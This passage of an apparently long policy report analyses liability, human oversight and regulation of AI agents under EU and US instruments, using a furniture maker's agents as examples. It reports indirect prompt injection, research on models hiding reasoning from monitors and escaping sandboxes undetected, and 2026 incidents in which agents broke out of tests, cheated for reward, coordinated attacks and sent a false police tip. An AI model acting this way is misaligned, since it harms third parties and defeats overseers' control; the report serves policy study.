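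If a family buys an agent to organise its online storage and the agent deletes ten years of photographs, the family could claim against the company that built the agent for the cost of recovering them. If a defect in the underlying model caused the deletion, the family could also claim against the model developer as the maker of a component. Each company would then be liable for the full amount, and neither could exclude this liability in its terms of service.

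The family could ask a court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refused, the court would presume the product was defective unless the company proved otherwise. The same presumption applies when a product fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim win compensation, even though the Act gives victims no right to sue.

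The directive doesn't cover much of the harm that agents can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data that people use only for work. It also excludes purely financial loss, which is probably the most common harm from an agent with a payment card. The rejected carpenter can't claim either, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage.

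### What NIST asks of an organisation

The AI RMF's Govern function covers accountability within an organisation. NIST suggests that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks, train those people, and have senior executives take responsibility for risk decisions. It also recommends an inventory of AI systems, policies for risks from other companies' software and data, and plans for when a supplier's system fails.

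This is good advice for the furniture maker, because staff would know whom to call when the recruitment agent behaves strangely, and the responsible manager couldn't assume that the IT department was watching it.

But nobody outside the organisation can use the NIST framework to demand an answer. It gives the carpenter no right to see the furniture maker's records, and NIST doesn't check whether the responsible manager exists. The White House Accord adds outside auditors and board committees at six AI companies, but it doesn't give the people an agent harms a right to an answer either.

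### An unauthorised purchase through three firms

A customer orders an oak table from the furniture maker and gives her card details for a €400 deposit. An employee tells the company's purchasing agent to find the wood and to ask before spending more than €500. The software company that built the agent runs it on its own servers, using a developer's model. The agent passes the job to a sourcing firm's agent, along with the customer's order file.

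By the time the instruction reaches the sourcing firm, it has become "find oak for this order, budget about €500". The firm's agent finds nothing suitable at that price. It orders €3,000 of oak in the furniture maker's name from a sawmill and pays with the card in the order file. The sawmill cuts the boards to size the same afternoon.

The customer agreed to pay €400, so she has a good case that the €3,000 payment was unauthorised. Under EU payment law, her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after she reports it. She doesn't have to work out which agent made the mistake. She can also complain to a data protection authority about the furniture maker sharing her card details.

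If her bank recovers the money from the sawmill, the sawmill has custom-cut boards and no payment. It will probably pursue the furniture maker, whose name is on the order. Contract law varies between countries, but a court could well hold a company to an order that its own agent initiated. The furniture maker would then try to recover the money from the sourcing firm for exceeding the instruction, or from the software company for garbling it. If its contract with the software company caps claims at a year's fees and the agent costs €80 a month, it can recover at most €960 from that company.

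To settle this, the firms need to know who dropped the instruction to ask first. They may not have the evidence:

| Firm | What it probably has | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | The employee's original message | What its agent told the sourcing firm |
| Software company | A record that the two agents were in contact | The exact wording, if it deletes messages after 30 days |
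| Sourcing firm | The order and the payment | Why its agent exceeded the budget and chose that card |
| Model developer | Which version of the model it was running | The full exchange, if it doesn't keep customers' data |
| Sawmill | An order in the furniture maker's name | Any sign that an agent placed it |

The most important record is the message between the two agents. If both firms have deleted it, each can blame the other's agent, and neither can prove its case. Running the agents again wouldn't settle the dispute, since they may word the instruction differently.

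The AI Act doesn't require any of these firms to keep that message. Buying wood isn't a high-risk use, so the logging duties and Article 26 don't apply. A loss of €3,000 is also unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the loss because it is purely financial.

Stricter rules for this purchase would close only part of the gap. If buying wood were a high-risk use, the software company and the furniture maker would have to keep their logs for six months, but the sourcing firm could still count as the supplier of an outside tool and so have no duty of its own to keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act. Pooling it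 could reveal patterns across incidents, but it wouldn't recover messages nobody kept.

### Whether companies can assess themselves

The AI Act relies heavily on companies checking their own work, and the providers of most high-risk systems make the final decision on whether those systems comply. Critics object that a company under pressure to sell an agent is a poor judge of whether the agent is safe. Aviation authorities also delegate part of aircraft certification to manufacturers, but the regulator keeps the final decision.

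The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there are no conformity assessments of agents to study. The best public evidence is Anthropic's published assessments of the risks from its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is a company's account of its own safety policy, and it is far more detailed than most providers' paperwork is likely to be. One of its main subjects is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

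Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and training.

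They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A serious problem with self-assessment is that a company can reach the right answer by a method that won't work next time. If the risk is low because the current model has limited capabilities, it may rise with each new model while the method keeps giving the same reassuring result.

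Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

Anthropic has also missed problems in its own systems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for misuse, and changed its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for cases in which its models had entered outside systems missed a set of records. Assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer, led the company to look again and find those records, which revealed another incident.

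Outside review can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR published a second version of the review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

A company that assesses itself may also write the standard it must meet. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated two thresholds in its safety policy, including the one for automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the policy had also dropped the company's commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He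 has a point, since nobody knows yet what the right thresholds are. But an authority that enforced a company's promises would constrain it little if the company could rewrite them first.

#### What outside evaluators can and cannot do

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. In an article on a Japanese news site, Akinai (2026) reported that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team.

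The first results show that access can help, but that a company can still withhold a lot from the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

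Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges's flat "No" to the title's question goes too far, since METR's reviews exposed weaknesses that Anthropic's own report had not conveyed, but the objection about authority still holds.

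In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit these claims, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. For example, Anthropic argues in its report that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and supports this with other claims that it rates "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Auditors have no agreed way to test these ratings, though they can check whether a log exists.

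#### Whether regulators could do better

Defenders of self-assessment reply that regulators lack both the staff and the access to replace it. They are largely right about staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, against a goal of 140, spread across six units that also handle subjects like robotics and "AI for Societal Good". METR had about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

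Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000, and over $724,000 in some roles |

The AI Office can't match what the companies pay, but the British institute, also a public body, pays considerably more than Brussels does. The AI Office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power it needs to test advanced models, while the institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

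The argument about access is weaker, because the European Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission has too few experts itself, and METR, which has the expertise, depends on Anthropic's permission. If the Commission used its power to appoint evaluators like METR's, developers would risk a fine for refusing them access and could no longer decide which of their findings the regulator was allowed to see.

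## Security controls and human oversight

A company can control an agent for three different reasons, and a control that serves one of them may do nothing for the others. The furniture maker's invoice agent can illustrate all three:

- *Security* protects the agent from attackers. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent's software keeps it from following them.
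- *Containment* protects other people from the agent. Nobody is attacking it, but it needs a missing delivery note and finds a password for the supplier's computer system in an old email. A block on outside logins keeps it from using the password.
- *Oversight* keeps a person able to intervene. The clerk notices odd payments, can see what the agent is doing and can halt it.

Security alone wouldn't keep the agent out of the supplier's system, because no attacker is involved. Security and human oversight can also conflict. A monitoring tool that copies all the agent's messages helps the clerk, but it gives a thief one more place to steal them from.

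| Rules or guidance | Security | Containment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Article 15 | Article 9, for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Article 14 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models (now) | Article 55, for the model and its hardware | Article 55, for large-scale risks | Only through the Code of Practice |
| June 2026 order | Agencies protect their networks and help others find flaws | Voluntary early access to models | Nothing |
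| AI RMF (voluntary) | One of its traits of a trustworthy system | Each organisation decides | Manage 2.4 |

### What high-risk systems will need

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system exists. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and update this assessment after the sale with what it learns from customers. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

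Providers also have to test their systems against measures and thresholds that they choose themselves before testing begins. The software company might decide that its recruitment agent must shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other.

Article 9 is limited as a means of containing an agent. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the furniture maker decides which passwords the agent gets. The risks it covers are also those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an agent's entry into another company's computers does not fit neatly among them. It might count if it exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

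Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system handles errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. This probably covers hidden instructions in an invoice, though the article doesn't mention them. The article addresses attacks on an AI system but has no rule for an AI system that breaks into other systems.

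Article 14 deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Some measures can be part of the product, and the deployer can carry out others. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

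- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

A safe state is harder to define for the recruitment agent than for a lift, which can stop at the nearest floor and open its doors. If someone stops the agent after it has sent rejections to 40 of 80 applicants, the other 40 are still waiting, and an interview invitation it scheduled for the next morning may still go out. The provider therefore has to work out in advance what the agent should finish, what it should cancel, and whether the stop reaches tasks it has started on other machines.

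Reversal has similar limits, since a manager can ignore a shortlist that a system recommends but can't unsend an email that it has sent. Much of Article 14 is better suited to systems that advise people than to systems that act. Its warning about automation bias, for instance, applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context. A provider that removes the approval step from an agent should therefore have to strengthen some other form of oversight. But the article doesn't specify how many actions one person can sensibly supervise. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

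Adding a person also does not guarantee a better decision. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The expert points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

### What the most capable models need already

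Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Theft of the weights is a particular concern, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards.

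The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these broad duties. Signatories agree to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, they test the model and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be.

Signatories then compare the results with acceptance criteria they set earlier. These criteria divide a risk into tiers, based mostly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Suppose a developer's tiers for cyberattacks run from "helps a novice" to "breaks into a well-defended network unaided". If tests place a new model just below the top tier, the developer has to allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for improvements after release. Signatories commit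 to respond to an unacceptable risk with measures such as restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

These criteria are closer to a binding limit than anything in the American instruments. Their main weakness is that each developer defines its own tiers. The AI Office sees these definitions and can object, but two developers could still place the same model in different tiers.

Under the Code's security commitment, a signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, including outside criminals and its own staff. It tracks everywhere it stores the model's weights, encrypts them and limits who can access them. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat, since it might try to copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage the developer's work. The same controls therefore have to protect against outside theft and contain the model. The security commitment doesn't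 apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. METR's small staff and the AI Office's trouble with recruitment make a failed search quite believable, and developers may use the second exception more often than the drafters hoped.

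The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In its entry on agents, the European Commission points to several passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use. Developers have to consider whether a model can work alone and plan far ahead, which tools it can access, and how closely people supervise it. The suggested safeguards are examples that developers can choose from, and they include ways to identify agents, special protocols for communication between them, and tools for monitoring incidents.

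An agent's ordinary failures may still fall below the level of systemic risk. An agent that deletes a furniture maker's order book would seriously harm that business without posing a large-scale risk to the EU. The Code helps with such cases mainly indirectly, because tests for loss of control may reveal behavior that would also cause smaller accidents.

### From NIST's off switch to its practices for agents

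The AI RMF's nearest equivalent to the stop button is recommendation Manage 2.4. Organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use, and people should know who is responsible for doing so. For the furniture maker, superseding the invoice agent could mean having the clerk make payments by hand. Disengaging it could mean cutting its access to the bank but letting it keep reading invoices. Deactivating it means switching it off.

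Manage 2.4 addresses whether an organization can stop a system in practice, which Article 14 mostly leaves to providers and deployers. A stop button is of little use if the only person authorized to press it is unavailable at night, or if the company can't pay its suppliers without the agent.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and has 72 subcategories, so Manage 2.4 will probably survive in some form. NIST has added a focus on agentic and generative AI and made the document easier to follow. It describes the draft as compatible with version 1.0, so existing users won't need to change much. This compatibility also suggests that agents have not led NIST to rethink the framework.

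In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published more specific advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that follows a criminal's hidden instructions doesn't meet this definition, because someone instructed it. The definition also doesn't depend on an agent having any motive, although Townsend (2026) uses the word "rogue" in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

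The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An unauthorised payment by an agent can be a control incident without any break-in.

Their ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several would help to contain an agent:

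- Give it only the access its task requires.
- Limit its network connections, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and route them through a monitored gateway.
- Tell it clearly what is outside the task.
- Build ways to block, contain or terminate its activity quickly.
- Verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting it resume.

The agencies also advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a sensible assumption, though it wouldn't apply to ordinary office software, which doesn't look for ways around security controls. The practices could have prevented much of the harm in this report's examples of agents that exceed their authority. But they are voluntary and mainly meant for developers rather than deployers such as a furniture maker, although the agencies say that some may also apply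 to deployers.

#### NIST's unfinished security documents

Several other NIST projects deal with agents or the security of AI, and most are unfinished.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile), a preliminary draft, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025). None of these headings describes an agent that does damage during a lawful task, though limits on access would also help prevent such damage.

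The control overlays are more technical and build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use for their computer systems. An overlay selects and adapts the controls for one kind of system, so security teams don't have to work through the whole catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. These could have more practical effect than the AI RMF, because agencies already have to use the catalogue and could ask their suppliers to meet the same controls.

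In February 2026 NIST also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Identity matters for accountability as well as security. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, the bank can't tell from its records which of them made a payment. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they have permission to do.

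In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce the damage. It should help engineers who now use different names for the same attack.

| Project | Latest status |
|---|---|
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Draft of 9 December 2026, with comments until 8 February 2027 |
| Incident practices for agents | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile, now "Cyber SI Profile" | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
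| Control overlays for agents | Planned; NIST has issued only an outline for predictive AI |
| Taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems | Draft of 9 November 2026, with comments until 18 December |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way, with work on agent identity |

NIST has not published the first full public draft of its Cyber SI Profile, a year after the preliminary draft, according to the *Cyber SI Profile* page. NIST therefore does not yet offer companies a complete set of controls for their AI agents.

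### What respondents told NIST about agents

NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and received more than 80 substantive replies in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. They also broadly agreed that agents need different treatment from chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with memory and delegated authority. The Boston Consulting Group wrote that security comes to depend on what a system "is permitted to execute".

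Respondents considered the greatest threat to be indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as the criminal's invoice. Several respondents, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argued that training a model to refuse is not enough. They wanted at least one fixed rule outside the model, such as the bank's list of approved suppliers. Two research organisations cited tests in which attacks that adapt to a model's defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

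There was less agreement on how to put this into practice. Many companies wanted each agent to have a verifiable identity, but several promoted their own designs as the foundation. Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become a barrier for competitors. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted agents to run in separate virtual machines instead of containers, a lighter form of isolation that shares the core of the host's operating system. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

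Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Lam doubt that it would stay voluntary, since insurers, courts and government buyers could start to expect companies to follow it. They are probably right about large suppliers, but a small business such as a furniture maker may never have an insurer that asks about its AI agents.

Anthropic and Microsoft had argued that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and NIST's October practices created a separate category for this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. It identifies future work, including updating NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users.

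### The arithmetic of approval

The simplest form of oversight is for a person to approve everything an agent does. Suppose the furniture maker's agent now handles most office work and takes 2,000 actions a day, such as opening a file, sending a message or paying a bill. A person needs 30 seconds to review each one:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or 16 hours and 40 minutes

Two people spending thirty seconds on each approval would not quite finish in a day, even if they did nothing else and took no breaks, so the company would save little by having the agent. Thirty seconds is also barely enough to compare an invoice with an order, and someone who has just approved 1,500 harmless actions will probably not read the next one carefully.

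One alternative is to review actions according to their risk. If only 100 of the 2,000 actions are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, a person could spend three minutes on each and finish in five hours. Several companies recommended this approach to NIST. Docusign warned that without it, an agent could renew a $1 million contract with no checkpoint. The framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, also includes sample risk tiers for agents and controls for human involvement (OCC, 2026).

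The company sees none of the other 1,900 actions and relies on a rule to sort them correctly. If the rule misses one important action in 20, five a day will go unreviewed. Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when the travel agent opened an inbox, read some CVs and booked five tickets.

Random checks can recover part of what is lost. If a reviewer looks at a random tenth of the remaining actions, which takes about an hour and a half, a mistake that happens once has a 10% chance of being among them. For a mistake that the agent makes ten times, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is:

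1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Sampling is therefore much better at finding bad habits than single disasters, and it usually finds them after the fact.

Limits on permissions work without a human reviewer. For example, a company's bank could reject any payment an AI agent tries to make to a new supplier and cap the agent's account at €2,000 a day. The company could then lose at most €2,000 a day through that account, however badly the agent behaves. But the bank would still pay a false bill for €400 from an approved supplier, and it would block an urgent, legitimate order for €2,300. After a few such delays, someone is likely to raise the limit.

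Automatic stops let the agent work until a monitor, usually another program, detects something suspicious. Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose two of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise an average of 1.8 correct alarms and about 20 false ones a day, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Staff who have to restart the agent some twenty times a day will be tempted to stop checking why it halted. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt them less often but miss more harmful actions.

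More reliable agents would ease these problems. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which they contrasted with today's agents. If those figures applied to each action, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would fail about twice a day at 99.9% and about once every 50 days at 99.999%.

For the furniture maker, the best arrangement is probably firm limits on money and logins, human review of the few actions that are hard to undo, and a monitor for the rest. Article 14 would allow a provider of a high-risk system to combine these controls. The monitor's quality is the hardest to judge from outside, and recent tests suggest it is getting worse.

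### Whether monitors can keep up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers now typically have one AI agent review another. The reviewer reads the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

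In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected oversight to weaken unless developers and governments intervened. By December, AISI had measurements, which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

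One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitoring the chain of thought reveals little about reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

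AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The tests did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm more than three times as often as earlier models' attempts.

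The result comes from a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and the calculation excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An office agent with normal safeguards and a well-built sandbox would have more difficulty escaping, and its attempts would be easier for the monitor to catch. The comparison with earlier models is still worrying because it suggests that a monitor that worked last year may miss more escapes this year, even if nobody has changed it.

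AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. This makes tests, which the Code of Practice depends on heavily, a less reliable guide to what a model will do in ordinary use.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网 reports that the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. For the furniture maker, the findings strengthen the case for limits on permissions, such as the bank's list of approved suppliers, which works whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning. The company still has to test these limits, because a model that can find flaws in other software may also be able to find flaws in the limits.

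The findings make the duty to monitor under Article 14 harder to meet. A provider could show in 2028 that a competent person with a good monitoring tool can detect anomalies in its recruitment agent. If the provider then replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, the same person with the same tool may detect fewer anomalies. The provider should therefore retest the monitor with each new model, even if the agent's purpose, permissions and stop button stay the same.

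## Whether the rules constrain autonomous systems: the 2026 incidents as a test

A rule can make a harmful action by an agent less likely only if four conditions hold:

- *Party*: the rule binds someone who is able to prevent the action.
- *Timing*: it applies when and where the action takes place.
- *Control*: it requires a safeguard that works against that kind of action.
- *Enforcement*: an authority checks compliance and can make a breach expensive.

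A rule must meet all of these conditions to work. Suppose a law required the furniture maker to have a clerk approve every payment by its invoice agent. The law binds a company that can stop a bad payment, and approval works as a safeguard. But if the law covers only agents in regular use, it won't stop the agent from paying a forged bill during a trial week. And if no inspector ever checks that the clerk is approving payments, the company may drop the step within a year.

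In 2026, agents from at least four developers entered other organisations' computer systems during tests, with no criminal directing them.

### What happened

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and didn't plan to release.

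The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. Jackson and Ford reported in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, in a statement quoted in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role the next day.

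OpenAI had received warnings before the July alert. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks earlier. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI concluded that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. It had also run the tests without safeguards it already used for customers. One was monitoring the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

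More OpenAI cases became public in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It also reports that researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on 23 July. In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious one, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

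The instructions in these tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. By 9 September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and revised that view. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide their actions.

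Two other disclosures involved Claude. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month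 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Some of the cases came from internal use, so the problem also occurs outside exercises in which a developer asks a model to break in.

Meta also said that its model had entered real systems during tests before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

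Most of the important dates for the legal analysis fall within five months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 2 June | Trump signs the June order |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its first three incidents |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
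| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 29 September | Six developers sign the Accord |
| 14 October | The US Federal Trade Commission sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |

### What each instrument required in July

| Condition | AI Act | US executive orders | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Met: binds the developers as model providers | Not met: bind federal agencies | Not met: binds nobody |
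| Timing | Disputed, because the agents were in tests | Not met: early access covers planned releases | Met: covers design and testing |
| Control | Partly met: broad duties on risk and security | Not met: no limits on agents | Partly met: general advice |
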